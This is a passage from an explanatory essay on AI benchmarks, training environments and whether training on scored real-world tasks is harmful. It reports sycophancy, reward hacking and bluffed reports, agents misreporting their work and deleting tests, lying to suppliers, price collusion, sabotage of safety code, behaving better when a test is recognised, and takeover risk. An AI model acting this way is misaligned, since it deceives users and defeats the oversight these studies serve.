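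Rules can change the records just as sharply. In early August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure computers. The following week, the computing power allocated to one kind of training experiment with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. An analyst who saw only the Astra figures might have concluded that researchers had lost interest in the model.

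More activity does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent writing code and running experiments and six spent choosing questions, waiting for computing power and interpreting the results. If agents make the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even if that part took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.7 times. OpenAI likewise says that the work hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort and becomes the bottleneck. It also reports that researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot.

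*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety and security report for the model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. OpenAI, by contrast, believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research. The two companies may be at different stages, but they may also mean different things by acceleration. An engineer whose agents fix her broken experiments overnight has good reason to call that acceleration, even if the next model comes out no sooner.

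### The company as its own examiner

Readers of these reports have to rely on companies to measure the agents they sell. Gear Live (2026) made this criticism of OpenAI's research intern, noting that the company "wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade." OpenAI also uses the results commercially. It repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labor when arguing that more capable models make more work worth doing for its business customers. It did not report in that passage how often the agents had succeeded.

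Still, the reports do not read like pure advertising. A company that wanted only to impress customers would probably not have published a 25% success rate for serving code, or its researchers' complaints about slop. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track how much AI is speeding up AI development. Companies can also have reasons to withhold impressive results. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about the speed of its research that METR had found most informative.

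The larger problem is that each company decides anew what to count each time it reports. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. Changing either the definition or the coverage could move the median even if people worked the same way as before. OpenAI changed its method between two reports published ten weeks apart, probably for good reasons, since the tools were changing quickly. But a favorable trend is weaker evidence when the company could choose the definition, the period and the chart after looking at the data than when it committed to the measurement in advance. CAISI made that kind of commitment when it tested DeepSeek's model.

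### When user ratings became a training signal

Usage records can become a training target like any other measurement, as they did at OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

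In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on user ratings to the model's training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings were a sensible choice because they came from real users with real questions, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

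But people also like to hear that they are right. Suppose users describe plans to quit their jobs and start doubtful businesses, and 60% of them give a thumbs-up to a candid answer while 75% give one to a flattering answer. Even if every user rates sincerely, training on these ratings will push the model toward flattery, which raises the average rating and makes the advice worse.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. It did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. The user trial could give little warning because it relied largely on users' approval, which the training had just been pushing up, whereas the experts were applying a different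 standard.

A thumbs-up measures whether someone liked an answer, while companies that study agents try to measure whether the work got done. That is harder to fake, unless the judge is a model that relies on the agent's own description of its work. If a developer uses such a judge's verdicts as a reward, agents may learn to write more convincing summaries, and the recorded success rate will rise as it did in the example where the judge passed 25 failures instead of 10. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the judge it uses for measurement out of training and by checking a sample of its verdicts against what happened later, such as whether the agent's code was still in use after a month or whether the researcher had to ask for the same fix again. The falling number of questions in OpenAI's support channel is a similar check, because a researcher whose experiment the agent only claimed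 to have repaired would soon return to the channel to ask a colleague.

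## The case that training on consequential tasks is harmless

After trouble like OpenAI's with user ratings, a company could decide to keep its measurements out of training. It could also decide that it had trained on the wrong thing, and that rewarding finished work would have served users better than rewarding answers they liked. On this second view, training for a test does damage only when the test is bad. If the test consists of client projects, a developer that trains its model until it passes will have a model that can do client projects, so the score is still accurate and people can use the model to get their work done.

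The argument has four premises:

1. The score captures everything that matters about the task.
2. The tested tasks represent the rest of the work.
3. A model's success at the task does no harm to others.
4. More capable AI is welcome.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, a higher score means the model is better at the work in general, however the developer raised it. Practice for the test then carries over fully to untested work, as in the earlier calculation where a heavily targeted score still explained 95% of the variation. If premises 3 and 4 also hold, the training benefits people.

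### Rewards from real consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its actions. They object to "human prejudgement," in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it, because a model trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded rewards," which come from the results. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than an expert who has only read the recipe. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

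This is an argument for getting closer to premise 1, because a reward based on results leaves out less than one based on someone's opinion of the work. By the same standard, GDPval's graders are prejudging, since they compare reports that no client has acted on.

Silver and Sutton also offer some support for premise 2. They cite the hypothesis that pursuing even one simple goal in a complicated world may require so many skills that broad intelligence results, but they don't rely on it. They instead propose a reward that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal and adapts when the user is dissatisfied. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when they see someone gaming the system, and they concede that it guarantees nothing. User satisfaction is again the final test, as it was with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, but the user would be judging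 a month of better or worse sleep rather than a pleasant paragraph.

Sutton has called AI development an "unalloyed good," according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. That is about the strongest possible version of premise 4. In their joint essay, Sutton and Silver are more cautious, warning of lost jobs and of agents that act on their own for long periods, giving people fewer chances to intervene. They also describe a natural limit on how fast such agents can improve, since an agent that learns from drug trials has to wait for the trials. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas.

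### The trade in training environments

The real consequences of a task can take months to appear, so developers mostly train agents on simulated work. In a training environment, a model learns by trial and error on a simulated task that is scored automatically. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which sells training environments, describes one in Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from top firms write a scenario based on a real case and outline the accompanying emails and files, which Mercor loads into a copy of Google's office software. The agent has to work out one oil tanker company's maximum liability under a statute, and its answer is scored with a rubric the lawyers wrote.

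Selling training tasks to AI labs is now a large business. Foody says that a leading lab might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, a price he mentions for legal tasks, that would cost $100 million a month. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks. An employee of one startup told them that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026 to build more environments. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed the million-dollar test, has invested in Plato, another startup that builds simulated jobs for agents.

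The founders of Mechanize, three former Epoch AI researchers, make the plainest case for this work. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promise environments that "capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs," including long tasks without clear criteria for success. They note that American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year. They expect living standards to be much higher if AI did all of that work, and they want this "as soon as possible." Dina (2026) explains in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that they began with software because a program can grade code. Google was then negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, and it had completed the deal by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

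Barnett and colleagues don't think premise 2 is true yet. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they write that models trained on a few narrow tasks "generalize poorly." They think the industry can fix this by buying representative tasks and doing far more training on a much wider variety of them. Their analogy is GPT-3, which learned from a huge range of text and often beat models tuned for a single purpose. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person six years of nonstop work. Barnett and colleagues estimate that matching the computing power used in a leading model's initial training would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years.

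The same product can be a test or a training exercise. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the startup Prime Intellect, presents that flexibility as a selling point. Mercor publishes a benchmark of professional work, APEX-Agents, and also sells training tasks. Foody wants experts to measure the limits of what models can do and developers to use the results to improve the models, so he intends his tests to steer research. Some of his customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, and he sets prices partly by what that is worth to them. If premises 1 and 2 hold, nobody should mind, because a company that reaches the top has built a better legal assistant. If either fails, Mercor may be selling training that inflates its customers' scores on its own test.

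Foody's evidence that training carries over to other tasks comes from a run on GLM-4.7, an older Z.ai model. Training on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. He says the training "generalized incredibly well" to GDPval and to an earlier Mercor test that has no simulated files to search, and produced nominal gains on some other benchmarks. This evidence is useful, though it comes from the seller, and it suggests that training carries over well to other written professional work but only slightly to more distant tasks.

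### Teaching to a good test

Silver and Sutton count exam results as a grounded reward, for example when an assistant teaches someone Spanish. An exam result is a real consequence of teaching, but the exam tests only a small sample of the language. Educators have argued for decades about whether teachers should teach to the test.

Lauren Resnick and Daniel Resnick argued in 1992 that teachers will teach whatever the tests reward, so schools should build tests worth teaching to. A multiple-choice grammar test leads to grammar drills, but if the exam is a half-hour conversation in Spanish, pupils have to prepare by speaking Spanish. Few people object when driving instructors teach to the driving test.

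In 2001, James Popham, an expert on educational testing, distinguished teaching the questions on a test from teaching the knowledge and skills that the questions sample. He accepted only the second, and he counted drilling on look-alike questions as teaching the questions. He would probably accept a developer training on thousands of varied legal tasks, but not on reworded copies of a benchmark.

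Kentucky tried something like the Resnicks' advice in the early 1990s. The state began assessing pupils with written-answer tests and portfolios of their work, and rewarded or penalized schools based on the results. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. But a panel that included the testing researcher Daniel Koretz reported in 1995 that the state's fourth graders did no better than before on the national reading test. The two tests differed, but such a large improvement in reading should have shown up on both. Although Kentucky's tests were closer to real schoolwork than most, teaching to them still raised scores much more than it raised reading ability.

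A model also practices far more than a pupil can. It may attempt the same task a hundred times, which gives it many chances to find a gap in the scoring. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. But unlike a school exam, which always stands in for something later in life, an AI test is sometimes the work itself.

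### A proof and a consultant's report

Suppose a company trains a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned in a similar way. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more with a proof checker. If the company's model then submits a proof of an unsolved conjecture and the checker accepts it, the proof is valid no matter how many similar theorems the model has practiced on or whether the company cared only about the score.

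Most of the errors that can still occur come from misstating the question. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If she forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, the checker will accept a trivial proof that every such number is 1 plus another number. Someone therefore has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. She may also want a proof that explains why the theorem is true, and the checker doesn't test for that. Apart from these problems, premise 1 holds about as well as it ever could.

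A benchmark made of such problems can even do without premise 2. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said of FrontierMath: Open Problems that "there's no generalization required," because some mathematician would care about each solution for its own sake. However, the score may reveal little about anything besides those problems.

Suppose a retailer with 80 shops asks a consultant which 12 to close. APEX-Agents has tasks in management consulting, which a language model grades with a detailed rubric. A rubric for the consultant's report might give points for calculating each shop's profit, including the cost of ending the lease, and making a clear recommendation. A model trained on thousands of similar tasks gets 95% of the points. But two shop managers have been recording online orders as shop sales. A consultant would have discovered this by calling them.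 The chairman will also never agree to close the shop in the founder's home town, which isn't written down anywhere.

Say the rubric covers 40% of what the client needs. Before training, the model meets half of the needs in the rubric and half of the others, so its report is worth 50 points out of 100 to the client. Training raises the part in the rubric to 95% and leaves the rest unchanged. The score has risen by 45 points, but the report is worth only 18 points more:

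0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68.

The client still gains from the training, though less than the score suggests. The gain disappears if the model gets worse at meeting the needs the rubric omits. For example, it might learn not to ask questions because a simulated client never answers them. If it then meets only 20% of those needs, the report is worth 50 points again. Adding up points can also overstate the report's value, since one mistake about the sales figures could make the whole report useless.

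Foody's own estimates suggest that such omissions are common. Most people tell him that 60% or 70% of their work involves other people, but he thinks only about 1% of tests measure how well models deal with others. He plans to add simulated coworkers. Burnham stresses that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, so a high score is evidence that a model can do self-contained tasks. He thinks it would have been foolish to expect more. His colleague Tom Adamczewski suspects that the complexity of long real-world tasks is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected models that could answer expert-level science questions to affect the economy much more than they did.

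Premises 1 and 2 are hard to satisfy together because the tasks that a computer can score most completely tend to be unlike most jobs. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Barnett and colleagues propose training models to rebuild existing software, because a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original, but they admit that such tasks are somewhat artificial. Reports for clients are much closer to ordinary office work, but scoring them leaves more out.

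### Accepting half of the argument

Premises 1 and 2 are about measurement, so researchers can test them. They can train a model on one set of tasks and see how well it does on other work, or ask clients whether they used the reports that scored well. Premises 3 and 4 are about whether faster progress is good, which no benchmark score can settle. An evaluator could disqualify a model that passed Suleyman's test by defrauding pensioners, but it is much harder to score the effect on wages when thousands of companies use a model that passed honestly.

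Someone may therefore accept that a proof-writing test stays accurate but still want to keep it from developers, because better AI mathematicians could speed up AI research before anyone knows how to control the results. An investor may welcome every gain in ability but still reject premise 1 for consulting. The investor would be happy for developers to train on as many simulated offices as they can afford, but would want to judge the product on different work.

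Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. If they did, it would be a sign of general ability, unless a lab had happened to buy a training environment that closely resembled one of the tests.

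## The case that training on consequential tasks is harmful

Critics make two separate arguments against training on consequential tasks. The first is that a score leaves something out even when the task is realistic, so training rewards a model for satisfying the scorer, sometimes by cheating. The second is that the training is harmful when it succeeds, because good measurements of valuable work attract investment and help developers improve their models faster, before anyone knows how to control much more capable AI. A perfect way to score professional work would end the cheating, but it would also speed up progress.

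### How training can reward a bluff

Suppose a company trains an agent to find out why a factory's costs have risen. The agent writes a report, and a scorer accepts or rejects it. The scorer doesn't know the true cause and has to judge from what the agent wrote.

At first, the agent investigates properly in 99% of its attempts. Investigating is hard, and only 20% of these attempts find the cause and pass. In the other 1%, the agent bluffs by picking a plausible cause and writing as if it had checked. These reports are wrong, but the scorer accepts 80% of them because they read well. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of a bluff quadruple every round. After five rounds, the agent bluffs in 91% of its attempts. Its pass rate has risen from 21% to 75%, while the share of attempts that find the true cause has fallen from 20%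 to 2%.

Nobody in this example wanted a dishonest agent, but the developer sees only a rising score. The example leaves out that agents also get better at honest work as they train. If proper investigations passed 90% of the time, bluffing would be the worse strategy and become rarer each round. The risk of training a dishonest agent is greatest when a task is hard to do honestly and easy to fake.

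Developers know that models can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and NIST warns that they have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this. More realistic tasks can make this harder, because an agent with files, a web browser and feedback on its progress has many more ways to earn a score than a model that can only pick an answer to a multiple-choice question.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, they found evidence of shortcuts in 67% of the records. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could make this comparison for only some of the shortcuts, so the figures do not describe a typical benchmark result. Some of the shortcuts were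 also innocent. In one case the agent submitted a solution from the published literature, and the score was misleading only because the task was supposed to test whether the agent could discover that solution itself.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether cheating in training leads to other misbehavior. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests in ways nobody had trained it to. For example, it cooperated with people who had malicious aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

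The researchers also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. This suggests that the harm came more from learning to do something forbidden than from the shortcuts themselves. The experiment shows that cheating in training can lead to worse behavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the information about cheating.

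A later Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI trained two open-weight models on examples of exploits, then tested whether they would also cheat on tasks with 13 kinds of exploit that the training had not included. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the tasks in about 25% of cases, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. A developer therefore can't predict from the training examples alone how much a model will cheat.

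### Cheating rates of released models

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for released models in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and it runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's report on it.

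| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results count against the idea that training on scored tasks always produces a model that habitually cheats. The most capable models are among those that cheat least, even though their developers surely train them on many scored tasks. The results also show that a company can release a model that cheats in most of its runs.

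A low cheating rate could mean that a model has learned to behave well when someone seems to be testing it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still recognize a new scenario as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work. Cheating rates also evidently depend a lot on the scenarios. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, though the two are tied on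 Gray Swan's.

Agents also misreport their work in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The true rate could well be higher, because observers can miss this kind of behavior. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds for the same reason.

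### An agent trained to make a million dollars

Suleyman's million-dollar test seems to avoid the problem of a persuasive report misleading the scorer, because it scores the agent on its bank balance. But the balance doesn't show how the agent got the money. The startup Andon Labs runs a small-scale version of such a test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and deals with customers.

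Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, it proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it invented the number.

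In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The lie saved up to 35 cents a can, which would raise the final balance just as good management would.

Research at Harvard Business School supports the same conclusion. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents running a simulated vending business for maximum profit engaged in a "broad pattern" of misconduct, though nobody had told them to cut legal corners.

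GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in Andon Labs' September comparison, $15,515, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 also lied and averaged only $9,235. So an agent can do very well on this test honestly, but training may still encourage lying, because reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another and not with a better model's. If Opus 5.5 usually ended the year with more money in the runs where it lied, training on the final balance would make it lie more.

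An agent trained to make a million dollars would learn a lot of ordinary business skill, such as finding customers and controlling costs. It would also learn when dishonesty pays. Suppose a false quote saves $200 when the supplier believes it and costs $1,000 in lost business when the supplier checks. If suppliers check 5% of quotes, a lie gains

0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $140

on average, and training will encourage it. If they check half, a lie loses $400 on average, and training will discourage it. An agent that can tell which suppliers check will learn to lie only to the others. Occasional checks during training may therefore produce an agent that is harder to catch, not an honest one. A developer can make the simulated suppliers check more often or subtract money for every lie, but it has to detect the lies first.

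These simulations tested models without training them, so they show how models already behave when told to maximize profit, and some of the behavior may be peculiar to the simulation. TechRepublic cautions that Opus 5's result does not prove how it would act in a live business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes an extreme case in which Claude Fable 5.2 identified Vending-Bench as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices. It came twelfth, and its familiarity with the published test seems to have lowered its score.

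### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that the habit of pursuing high scores could end in disaster. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said in a lecture in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." On a podcast a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

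Christiano's concern starts with the same gap between the score and the job. Training gives a model an incentive to score high on a task, which is not the same as helping people, and models are learning to exploit the difference. People can often catch this now because they understand the work, but they may not be able to once AI systems are much better than people at almost everything. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of that happening within a year if developers do not slow down. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he also said systems can notice they are being tested and adjust their behavior, so a clean test result would offer limited reassurance.

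The experiments support the early steps of this argument, that training can teach a model to satisfy its scorer and that the habit can spread. But cheating rates don't show how likely a future system is to try to take control, let alone succeed, and Christiano's percentages are his own judgment. His worry applies to reinforcement learning on any kind of task. Consequential tasks add to the worry because an agent that has learned to earn money, persuade strangers and work unsupervised for months would be harder to stop if it pursued the wrong goal.

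### Better scorers and different tests

The obvious reply is that developers can fix the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the environments reduced the rate at which agents exploited them by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making the agents less successful at the tasks. This works out to a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, so developers have every reason to make such changes.

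In the same work, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This fits the factory example, where bluffing is worthwhile only if honest work seldom succeeds. Developers keep moving to harder tasks as their models improve, so they may keep returning to tasks hard enough to make cheating worthwhile. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders and repairs to exploitable tasks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

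Another reply is to train on some tasks and test on others. This catches a model that has learned only the quirks of its training tasks, but a model that has learned to write convincing bluffs will do well on any test whose scorer is fooled by them. The evaluator therefore needs a different scorer as well as different tasks. In the factory example, the evaluator could send an accountant to check whether the report identified the real cause.

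A hidden check that resembles the visible one can still miss cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which it was easy to cheat and compared ways of detecting it. Adding hidden test cases helped very little, but a language model that judged the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. Such a judge stays independent only if the developer keeps it out of training.

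### When better measurement speeds up AI

Some people would object to training on consequential tasks even if nobody could cheat on them. They believe AI is already advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe, and that good tests speed it up further. A test built from real jobs shows investors which paid work AI could soon do. It also lets developers try many more training methods, because a company that can measure within a day whether a new method improves legal work doesn't have to wait for feedback from clients.

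Ajeya Cotra, whose team ran Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks, consulted the people most likely to object to it. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits were larger, because good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and could trigger precautions when models reached dangerous levels of ability. She asked them to try to avoid what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic will probably take it, even if most of the others think it's a mistake.

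In September 2023, Cotra sent her survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing extinction-level risks from AI. Of the 30 who answered, 11 considered the plan positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative." Even if all 17 who didn't answer were opposed, a slim majority (25 of 47) would be in favor. Still, 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn. The answers are also opinions about what benchmarks would do, and they come from people Cotra chose, who had read her summary of the arguments.

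Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He thought such tests had a good chance of giving a false sense of security and missing the real problems. He also did not believe anyone had a workable plan for what to do if the tests did find dangerous abilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on current methods and into alternatives to them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought it depended on how much research into advanced agents the money would pay for or encourage. A $5 million training run on a wide variety of game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought smaller experiments under about $1 million were probably good.

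Developers have since gone far beyond what worried Habryka. By Foody's figures for the trade in training environments, a leading lab could spend $5 million on tasks in a day or two, and $25 million, the amount the call gave out, in about a week. The call looks small beside the labs' own spending, but these figures don't show whether benchmarks like those it funded helped create the demand.

### Grants to people who build agents

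A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the call for awarding at least two grants to professors who were developing agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office tasks led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source programming agent OpenDevin. Together the two grants made up about 6% of the money the call gave out.

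Open Philanthropy had foreseen the issue. In a webinar about the call, its program officer Max Nadeau explained that researchers would have to put some work into building a capable agent, since a poor one would make current models look weaker than they are. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. But other people can also use an agent that was improved to make a measurement accurate.

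In reply to the complaint, one commenter defended paying people who do both helpful and harmful work to do more of the helpful kind, especially when the funder can easily check whether they delivered, as with a benchmark. The commenter conceded that a benchmark gives developers a target, but expected a new one mostly to replace other targets of similar quality. The commenter was still mildly skeptical that the grants were good, mainly because many such projects turn out underwhelming.

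### Has any benchmark sped up AI?

People in these debates cite no measurement of how much any benchmark has sped up AI. This would be very hard to measure, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without a given test. Progress usually follows a popular benchmark, but researchers also tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve.

The best historical candidate for a test that sped up AI progress is probably ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs with a yearly contest in recognizing what they show. In 2012, a neural network won with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. The contest drew attention to this result, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. But ImageNet also supplied more than a million training images, and faster processors had recently made large networks practical, so how much the contest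 contributed is unknown.

Developers now depend less on outside tests because they have their own. In one online discussion, a defender of capability benchmarks argued that developers already know where their models need to improve, so another public test makes no significant difference to their progress. But Foody's customers will pay to lead a particular leaderboard, which suggests that a public test can influence what developers train for. That influence could leave the overall speed of AI progress unchanged if developers only moved effort from one kind of work to another.

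Participants in a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum did not agree on whether benchmarking does net harm. One thought it probably did, because it gives rival companies clear targets, helps them measure their progress and encourages investment. This participant thought it would do net good only if it led to a slowdown or a change in policy, and that no test result would ever raise alarm the way an obvious leap in ability or a real accident could. Another could not think of a case in which people with power had acted on a worrying benchmark. Supporters of benchmarks reply that governments cannot set a threshold for ability without a way to measure it, and that many policymakers would favor stricter rules if they thought AI was going to matter.

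Test results have sometimes led to action, at least inside a company, as when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra over preliminary signs of hacking ability. But OpenAI was responding to its own evidence of a specific danger, so the example supports testing for dangerous abilities more than it supports measuring how well AI does ordinary jobs. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent to Cotra's survey, was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities because they do less to advance AI in general.

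Evaluators can try to warn the public while giving developers less help. If they keep the tasks secret and test each model only once, developers can't use the test for daily experiments, but a published score may still attract investors. If they also keep the scores secret, or show them only to governments, the scores won't attract investors, but they won't warn the public either.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a public benchmark brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks but has a 5% chance of persuading governments to take precautions worth an extra year of preparation. On average, it adds 2.6 weeks of preparation and takes away two. If the chance is 1%, it adds only about half a week, which is less than it takes away. Soares doubts that anyone would know what to do with a warning, which is a reason to choose the lower figure.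 The higher one would be more plausible if a government had a plan ready.

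## Does a measurement stay informative once developers know about it?

An evaluator can keep every test item secret, but it usually has to announce what kind of work the test covers so that people can interpret the scores. A developer can then build thousands of similar tasks and train on them. The score will almost certainly rise, but people disagree about how much of the gain carries over to work outside the test. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, whether one could learn a little or a lot from a heavily targeted score depended on how much of the gain carried over.

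*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* screens its training data for leaked test items. This kind of check is meant to let through new tasks that call for the same skills, so it doesn't show whether a measurement stays informative once developers know about it.

### Four months of Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released Agents' Last Exam in June. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. In a typical video task, the agent has to track a running cheetah in one clip, cut it out, place it in footage of a race and match the colors. A program usually scores the agent's files against the expert's. Many tasks give no points unless the agent's work passes an initial check, for example that the path of a cutting tool doesn't collide with anything.

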